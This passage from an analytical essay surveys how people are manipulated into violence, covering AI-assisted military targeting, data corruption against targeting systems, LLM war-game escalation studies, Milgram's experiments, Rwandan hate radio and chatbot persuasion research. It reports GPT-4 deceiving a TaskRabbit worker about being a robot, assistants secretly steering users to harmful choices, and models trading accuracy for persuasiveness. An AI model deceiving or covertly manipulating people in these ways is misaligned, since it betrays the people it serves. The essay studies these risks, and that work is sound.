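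The Pentagon does not seem to have published its own inquiry. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In May the head of Central Command acknowledged that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It had apparently still not appeared in November.

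### Whether people or software caused the strike

Many people blamed AI at first. In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were at fault. They said the base had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and analysts had missed a school that anyone could find on the internet. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can search far more information than a human team.

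Reports of what the software did that day are hard to reconcile. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, because if a program sorts an old list and puts 1,000 entries at the top, people could describe that as either suggesting targets or only arranging them.

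The evidence suggests that people caused the false entry. Before the war, they classified the building, failed to connect their databases and left the correction where nobody would see it. It is still unknown whether Maven moved the school up the list or helped a commander approve it faster. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, investigators considered human error, an AI-assisted mapping system and a combination of the two, but officials thought the AI system was an unlikely cause.

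A wrong entry in a paper file could have killed the same children. But a slower process would have given people more chances to notice the error, and fast software removes some of those chances without anyone deciding to take the risk. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In Albergotti's article, he also warned of people "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

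Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and flags anything odd. Such a program would probably have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the existing software had already prompted people to check the old intelligence, and they ignored the warning and trusted the entry. Another warning would help only if someone had time to act on it and could delay the strike.

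### Lavender

Israel's army used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean that about 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

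The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds-long reviews is probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This is still a criticism of the army, though a different one. Telling officers to slow down could fix rushed reviews, but it would not fix a standard that is too low. If commanders have decided that a weak match is good enough, a careful officer may spend an hour on a file, find that it meets the standard, and approve an attack on a civilian.

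### When an error becomes manipulation

Nothing published about Minab suggests that anyone wanted the officers to believe a school was a naval building. The entry was an error, like the tired translator's. It would have been manipulation if an enemy had altered the entry so that American officers would bomb a school and disgrace their country.

Militaries have to expect opponents to corrupt the data their targeting software relies on. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes this a possible military strategy. Opponents can do it without touching the software by giving its sensors something false to observe, as armies did with dummy tanks. They can also try to change stored records or the system's training data. They may want to protect a real base by making it look harmless, or to make the enemy waste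 missiles on an empty shed. A third party that wants a war to spread might try to provoke a strike that neither side could forgive.

Deliberate corruption is harder to catch than ordinary error because the deceiver can choose where to put it. A system that is right in 99% of ordinary cases may be wrong in every case an opponent has prepared, and tests on ordinary cases would not reveal this. A second check will not help if it uses the same records. If three programs agree because they use the same corrupted database, the officer has received one source's information three times, as Nasser did in 1967.

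A good record can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In their own study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time) as when they were told testing was still under way (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and in a real army it would usually make sense. But the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets could not use the label to judge whether the advice was right. Someone who can falsify a system's test results may therefore have more influence over trained officers than over untrained people.

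A commander can get the answer he wants without falsifying anything. Suppose software scores everyone in a city on how likely they are to be a fighter, and the commander chooses the score at which a person goes on the target list. At a cut-off of 90, the list has 1,000 names, 50 of them civilians. Lowering the cut-off to 70 expands the list to 4,000 names, 800 of them civilians, so the share of mistakes rises from one in 20 to one in five. If the screen shows only that each person "meets the threshold", the reviewing officer sees no difference.

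A commander who announces a lower cut-off, explains the expected errors and accepts responsibility for them is not manipulating his officers, because they can judge the order, even if it is a terrible one. He manipulates them if he lowers the cut-off quietly and relies on their belief that the list is as strict as before. He could do much the same by turning off the warnings about old intelligence, or by ranking officers by how many targets they approve. It is less clear whether someone who dismisses a warning for convenience is manipulating anyone. If he passes the target on knowing that the next person will assume somebody checked it, he is relying on a false belief, though he may only be in a hurry.

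The officers who approve such a list are also useful to the commander because, if a journalist later asks who chose the targets, he can truthfully answer that a human reviewed every one.

### Language models as advisers on war

Maven's users ask which buildings to strike in a war that has already begun. A president could ask a language model a larger question, such as whether to answer an attack with force, and his staff could ask it without telling him. There is no public evidence that any government has gone to war on such advice. Researchers have placed models in simulated crises to see what they would advise.

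In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published one of the larger tests, which put 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts to seven models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended escalation more often than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models also often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. An adviser who wants a particular answer might therefore get it by choosing which model to consult.

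In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They could choose from many actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent's demands, even when it was losing.

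GPT-5.2 was cautious in Payne's games with no fixed end, and it lost all of them. When the games had a deadline, it became much more willing to escalate and won three quarters of them. An adviser who invents a deadline to hurry a president could include the same deadline in a question to a model, and that may change what the model recommends.

These games do not show that a model would persuade a president to start a nuclear war. The models played the leader themselves, so no human could refuse, and the contest had a winner but no real deaths. They might advise a real government more cautiously, and developers have since replaced all three models. People also behave differently in games, so a fair test needs human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.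 The models and experts made fairly similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. None of these studies measured how far a leader would follow a model's advice, which is what automation bias would affect.

A model can also give different advice each time it is asked the same question, because these systems usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a model recommends a strike one time in ten. If an aide who wants a strike asks it ten times, the chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. He can then show the president that answer and delete the rest. The document is genuine, and the president may trust it more than the aide's own advice because he thinks software has no stake in the decision.

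Models trained on human approval can learn to give people the answer they seem to hope for, so even an aide who honestly describes the crisis as he sees it may get his own opinion back in more confident language.

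## Obedience, incitement and people deceived into killing

Presidents and officers decide on violence, but other people usually carry it out. Someone may take part in an attack because an authority tells him to, because a speaker has persuaded him that it is right or necessary, or because he does not know what he is doing. These reasons often overlap, since a militiaman may obey his commander and also believe what he hears on the radio about his neighbours. But a person who obeys may have no false beliefs, like the commander who doubts a forged telephone call and bombs the warehouse anyway. A person who unknowingly carries a bomb need not obey or hate anyone.

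### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he told them was a memory study at Yale University. Each volunteer acted as a teacher and had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When teachers hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told them to continue. In the standard version, in which the learner shouted protests from the next room, 25 of 40 people went up to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the procedure had expected about one person in 800 to do so.

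Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. In these, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the end, so most refused at some point.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another teacher presses the switch and the volunteer only reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
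| Nothing (standard version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
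| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Few participants wanted to hurt the learner, since hardly any went to 450 volts when they could choose the level themselves. But almost all carried on when someone else pressed the switch. This version most resembles modern military work, in which many people prepare an attack and very few fire a weapon. Haslam and colleagues found that none of the ten psychology textbooks they checked recognised this version's importance.

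Seeing two other people refuse also greatly reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments, which gives a manipulator who wants others to use force good reason to keep doubters away from them. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) makes this less certain. It repeated one of Milgram's versions with 70 adults, some of whom first watched another teacher refuse. Seeing one person refuse did not significantly reduce obedience, possibly because Milgram had used two.

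For ethical reasons, Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. According to Medical Xpress (2008), 70% of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. Of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts, 79% went on to the maximum of 450. At the same rate, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but this was not tested.

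It is also unclear how many of Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting anyone. Dolan (2019) describes an analysis of unpublished data in which those who believed the shocks were real tended to be more defiant. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter recorded straight after the sessions. The British Psychological Society reports that most participants said they doubted anyone had come to serious harm. Participants who had just gone up to 450 volts had an obvious reason to say this, so the interviews probably overstate the doubt. But if many people saw through the deception, the experiments are weaker evidence of willingness to kill than their fame suggests.

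Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, adds that Milgram adjusted his procedure to get high compliance and that his teaching film played down resistance. Lönnqvist still accepts that the experiments show how strongly a situation can influence people. The differences in compliance between versions of the experiment are good evidence of that, although some versions may have been easier to believe.

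### Following orders or serving a cause

Milgram thought an obedient person enters an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue instead that people do harm for causes they identify with. On their account, Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed they were helping science. Haslam and Reicher also cite Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. Eichmann worked out many of the practical details himself, and he disobeyed superiors whom he considered insufficiently committed to extermination.

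Their most striking evidence is that volunteers tended to go on when the experimenter told them that "the experiment requires that you continue", but typically refused when he said they had no other choice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because he gave the blunt order last, to people who had already resisted his milder requests. Haslam and Reicher also point out that obedience fell when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, where people should have identified less with the science. There, 19 of 40 volunteers went to the end. But when Nick Haslam and his colleagues analysed all the versions of the experiment together, they found no reliable effect of the setting.

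Direct tests of the idea have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told some people that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science, which seems less like a typical science. The neuroscience group followed unpleasant instructions for longer in two studies, but not in a third.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions are also evidence against the idea that his volunteers were devoted to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 of them. For each shock, the teacher had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. People who went to the end broke this procedure in 48.4% of their shocks, compared with 30.6% for people who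 later quit. Most often, they read the next question while the learner was screaming and could not hear it. Someone who cared about the memory study would have waited. Those who didn't wait may have been rushing to finish an unbearable task, or may not have taken it seriously.

A simpler explanation of Milgram's results is that people find it hard to stop something they have begun. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists this among several rival explanations. A participant who did not stop at 300 volts would find it awkward to explain stopping at 315. Nasser was in a similar position in 1967, when each step he took towards war made the next harder to avoid.

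No single explanation fits everyone, and even trained soldiers do not obey automatically. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), all 53 officer cadets refused at least one order to shock another person, and six refused more than 90% of the time. The cadets still disobeyed less than civilians.

### Instructions from a machine

If people obey because they hand responsibility to an authority, they should obey a machine as readily as a person once they accept that it is in charge. If they obey because they believe in a cause, it matters more who controls the machine. Soldiers would then follow a program they regard as part of their own army, but ignore the same program if they thought a foreign company controlled it. Both theories predict high obedience to a robot in a university laboratory, because the university gives the robot authority and a scientific purpose,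 so an experiment there can show whether people obey machines but not which theory is right.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) compared how people obeyed a human and a robot who told them to give electric shocks. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants in each group pressed all ten shock buttons. Two people withdrew from each group, which implies that each had only about 20 members. With groups that small and nearly everyone obeying, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

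People obey robots much less than they obey humans when the task is dull, perhaps because walking away from a machine feels less rude. Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked volunteers to rename thousands of computer files. With a human in charge, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under a small humanoid robot. In another experiment, military cadets had to find hostile targets in radar images and could stop when they liked. They continued for about 28 minutes on average under a human coach, but for only 8 to 11 minutes under robots. In Milgram's experiments, people also obeyed recorded instructions less than they obeyed an experimenter in the room.

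A machine may be more influential if it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six people working for the researchers, who gave answers that most people reject. Four of the six spoke before the participant did. Other participants heard the same answers from what they thought was an AI system, either alone or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In fact, a researcher was playing recordings in a robotic voice. The researchers scored each group by how far its answers were from a set of predicted answers, which they derived from a control group that heard nobody else's answers. They took a lower score to mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 for people who heard the human majority,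 1.23 for those who heard the AI give reasons, and 1.56 for those who heard only its answers.

On this measure, the supposed AI had nearly as much influence as the human majority when it gave a reason, and clearly less when it did not. This looks more like persuasion than obedience. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because the control group had heard no answers to conform to. Participants also answered questions only about imaginary people, so the experiment does not show that an AI could talk someone into hurting a real person.

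### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, militias, soldiers and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described killing them as self-defence. In terms of the action threshold, this exaggerated both the probability of an attack and the harm of waiting for it. RTLM also made it clear that the new government would not punish killers, which was true. The implied threat to Hutus who refused was also real, since militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener who joined in because he believed a lie about his neighbours was clearly manipulated, but this is less clear if he correctly saw a chance to loot their houses or was afraid for his own life.

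*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much violence the radio station RTLM caused in Rwanda. The station's founders may have put their transmitters where people already supported them, so differences in violence between places with good and poor reception could partly reflect that existing support. The paper therefore used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same district may be equally far from a transmitter and equally high up, but a hill may block the signal to only one of them. Software that engineers use to plan broadcasts predicted which parts of each village could receive RTLM.

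To measure participation, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. His main equation was, in simplified form,

log(h) = β × r + controls + district effect + error,

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception. The controls include distance from the transmitter and altitude, and the district effect removes anything that neighbouring villages have in common. What remains in β is the effect of reception, provided that the hills are unrelated to other causes of violence. Yanagizawa-Drott found no link between reception and other village characteristics such as population density, which supports this assumption. Reception of a different station that did not call for genocide had no effect on violence.

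When the share of a village with reception rose by one standard deviation, about 23 percentage points, participation rose by 12 to 13%. Nationwide, he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, roughly 10% of everyone prosecuted for violence. The 10% is a share of participants, and the share of deaths could be higher or lower.

The station had a much larger effect on the militias than on other civilians. Of about 77,000 people prosecuted for organised violence, the broadcasts account for some 22,000. Only 6,000 of these joined because of reception in their own village, and 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages. The station's influence on the militias therefore seems to have spread mostly by word of mouth or by example. One militiaman used to spend his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climb down and tell people what he had heard.

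In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Scott Straus disputes the popular idea that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most said an official, another prominent person or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. He adds that most of the killing took place in April, whereas the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. However, only four of the 34 transcripts he could study definitely come from the worst weeks, so the record may be missing earlier broadcasts that were just as extreme.

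Straus wrote this before Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared in 2014, and the two conflict less than they seem to. If radio accounts for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine tenths took part for other reasons. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM could also truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with it. Among the perpetrators Straus surveyed, those who said radio had incited them were more likely to be leaders and committed more violence, although they may already have been the most violent. A later version of his article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still describes the effects as "marginal and conditional".

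Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott also seem to disagree about the power of RTLM's transmitters. Straus cites a technician who testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott relied on government records that put the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates of which villages could hear RTLM would be badly wrong.

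*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) argues that radio reception doesn't show who listened. About 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Men could carry radios to hillside fields with a better signal, or listen in bars and at a neighbour's house. When Danning removed radio reception from the statistical model, the model predicted violence in other villages just as well.

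These are reasons to distrust the exact figure of 10%, but they do not show that the true effect was smaller. If people in villages with poor reception often heard RTLM elsewhere, the comparison would tend to understate the station's influence, because the two groups of villages differed less in what they heard. A real cause may also improve predictions only slightly, especially when differences between districts explain most of the variation. The evidence best supports the view that RTLM brought tens of thousands of people into a genocide that would have happened without it.

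### Facebook in Myanmar and Germany

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the following year that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Its head, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, saying that social media had played a determining role. In its report, the mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it called for an independent investigation. Soldiers did much of the killing, and they had orders regardless of what civilians were reading.

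The New York Times reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military had run Facebook pages disguised as news sites and celebrity fan pages. According to the newspaper's sources, military intelligence used such accounts in 2017 to warn Buddhists of imminent Muslim attacks, and told Muslims that nationalist monks were organising protests against them. If both groups prepare to defend themselves, each can take the other's preparations as confirmation of the warning.

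There is better evidence on cause and effect from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 incidents against refugees between 2015 and early 2017, ranging from vandalism to arson and assault. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party. In weeks with many such posts, incidents rose more in towns where more people used Facebook.

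A crime by a refugee could produce angry posts and revenge attacks in the same week, even if nobody read the posts. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off for reasons unrelated to refugees, much as Rwanda's hills cut villages off from RTLM. During outages the link between posts and attacks became much weaker. This is good evidence that social media contributed to the attacks, but it does not show how, because an outage stops people both from reading hateful posts and from arranging to meet outside a refugee hostel. Müller and Schwarz think Facebook helped hostile views spread and turn into violence, but do not claim that it created the hostility.

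### People who do not know what they are doing

Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting someone when they were not. People can also be tricked into harming someone without knowing it, and the criminal-law term for such a person is "innocent agent". On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show.

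In August 2018 a Malaysian High Court judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that the prosecution had presented enough evidence to require the women to present a defence. Airport cameras had filmed them hurrying to the toilets to wash their hands, which he took as a sign that they knew the liquid was dangerous. The defence pointed out that Huong had gone back to the airport two days later, where police arrested her. Her return is easier to explain if she expected to film another prank than if she was a trained assassin.

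In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without explanation, and the court released her without acquitting her. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means and went home in May. Four North Korean men, whom prosecutors accused of planning the killing, had left Malaysia on the day of the attack and never stood trial. No court made a final ruling on what either woman had known, and although their story is believable, a guilty person would tell the same one.

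Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine have used people in this way. In October 2022 a lorry bomb damaged the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea and killed the driver. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of Ukraine's security service (SBU), later said that his agency had organised the attack and had not told many of those involved about the plot. He said the people Russia had arrested were just going about their usual business. A Russian court nonetheless sentenced eight men to life imprisonment in November 2025. Maliuk had a reason to protect anyone who had knowingly helped him, but an admission from the organiser is still stronger evidence than the defendants' denials.

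The SBU in turn accuses Russian intelligence of recruiting Ukrainians online, many of them teenagers, for arson and bombings. By mid-2025 it said it had detained more than 700 people for such crimes since spring 2024, about a quarter of them under 18. In several cases in 2025, explosives went off while recruits were carrying them, and the SBU says Russian handlers detonated them remotely. Some of these recruits apparently knew they were carrying a bomb but not that they were meant to die with it. Others did not know they had been given a bomb. The Guardian reported that one young man who had agreed to deface a police station with paint looked in the bag he had collected and found a bomb.

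The SBU is a party to the war and wants to frighten off potential recruits, so its claims need independent confirmation. Recruits also have a strong reason to say they knew nothing. Many probably suspect that an easy, well-paid job for a stranger is illegal but never imagine that it could kill someone. Someone who deliberately avoids asking is partly to blame, though he may still badly misunderstand what he is doing.

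Milgram's volunteers were much less likely to continue when the learner was near them, and less likely still when he was a friend. Deceiving people about the act itself also removes this restraint, the one that most often stopped the volunteers. A courier who thinks he is carrying paint doesn't know there will be a victim. He may be kind, hate the war and distrust authority, and still deliver the bomb, so his best protection is to check what is in the bag.

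### AI agents that hire people

Software can now hire people for such errands. When researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had to operate the website for it. In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened where AI agents can find and pay people for physical tasks such as collecting a parcel. A Wired reporter who offered his services there found mostly publicity work for AI companies and earned nothing.

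Such a site could make it easier to use an unwitting person, because the person who wants the job done never has to speak to the one who does it. Whoever instructs the AI agent can also leave the purpose out of its instructions. But the agent's messages and payments leave a record for investigators, and developers can train it to refuse suspicious jobs. There seems to be no public record of an AI agent hiring someone for an attack, and human recruiters carried out the deception in Kuala Lumpur.

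## Conversational AI as a persuader

A manipulator can use a courier who thinks he is carrying paint without persuading him to attack anyone. To get someone to attack knowingly, or to support a war, the manipulator has to change what that person believes or push him to act on what he already believes. RTLM's announcers could do this to a whole region at once, but they could not answer each listener's doubts as they came up, which a chatbot can do at any hour and for very little money. Researchers have tested chatbots' persuasiveness on more than 100,000 people, though never with violence as the goal.

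### How far a conversation moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults over 707 political issues. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The average version of the chatbot moved people's ratings 9.4 points further than no persuasion did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

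Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. Before the 2024 election, a team led by Hause Lin had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the shift at two to three points out of 100, still more than political advertising usually achieves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that purpose.

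The same team also tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points. Few Americans had thought much about psychedelics, whereas most had already made up their minds about Trump. A sudden crisis with a country that voters know little about probably resembles the ballot measure more than the election, at least in its first days.

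### Contests with paid human persuaders

People also try to persuade each other, so a chatbot adds a new danger only if it is more persuasive or cheaper than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing minds. Of these, 43 came back after eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them.

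| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write rather than from insight into people. It might lose that advantage in speech, because listeners can't take in words as fast as the AI can produce them. The participants were also all strangers to their persuaders, and nobody has tested a chatbot against an adviser the listener has known for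 years, such as a general who briefs a president.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Someone would therefore have to keep talking to people to maintain their support for a war, unless that support was only needed for a vote the following week.

### Facts, training and personal details

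In the 2025 British study, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than anything else. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved them 8.3. Models told to make moral appeals did worse than those told only to persuade. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Lin's team found that chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when they could not use facts.

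It is unclear why quantity matters. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Only in this last case would the chatbot be exploiting a fault in their thinking.

Training can make a model considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations from the British study to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A militia or a fringe party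 could afford to use the same training method.

A conversational AI trained to change minds will exploit a listener's weaknesses whenever that works better than a good argument.

Personal details made the models more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. In the British study, giving the models a person's opinions, age, party and similar facts increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. None of this research tested a chatbot that someone had confided in for months.

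As the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. When told to rely on facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible would shift people's views by about 16 points. It would make 22 claims in a conversation lasting a few minutes, and 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate.

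The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A model that has to keep producing evidence probably runs out of good evidence and continues with false claims. The listener gets little warning of this. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no bearing on whether people felt that the persuader, human or AI, had lied to them.

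People resist persuasion by a chatbot whose motives they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics among people who saw it as politically biased. This distrust offers some protection against an enemy's chatbot, but it also means that a chatbot people trust is more useful to a manipulator.

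### From opinions to actions

Changing people's minds is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

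The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but they gained signatures mainly among people who already did. When it comes to violence, the effect on supporters is more worrying. The Germans who attacked refugees during weeks of angry Facebook posts were probably already hostile, and a propagandist who wants attacks rather than votes only needs to reach people like them. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and these experiments do not show that the same methods could get a sympathiser to commit a crime.

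In these experiments, the chatbots argued openly for a cause. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made imaginary choices about purchases and personal conflicts with an assistant that was either neutral or secretly steering them towards a harmful option. In the choices about purchases, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative assistants, compared with 36% (according to the paper's abstract) or 28% (according to its results) with the neutral one. In the choices about personal conflicts, the rates were about 42% and 13%. Between 76% and 87% of the people who were manipulated described their chatbot as helpful.

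Some of the manipulative assistants also had a list of psychological tactics, but it made almost no difference to how many people switched. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that using manipulative techniques more often does not reliably change more minds. In their tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempts to frighten people or make them feel guilty were associated with smaller changes of mind, and maligning another group with larger ones. The result for maligning groups is worrying because it bears on incitement, but the researchers tested many such correlations and some may be due to chance.

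### What companies test

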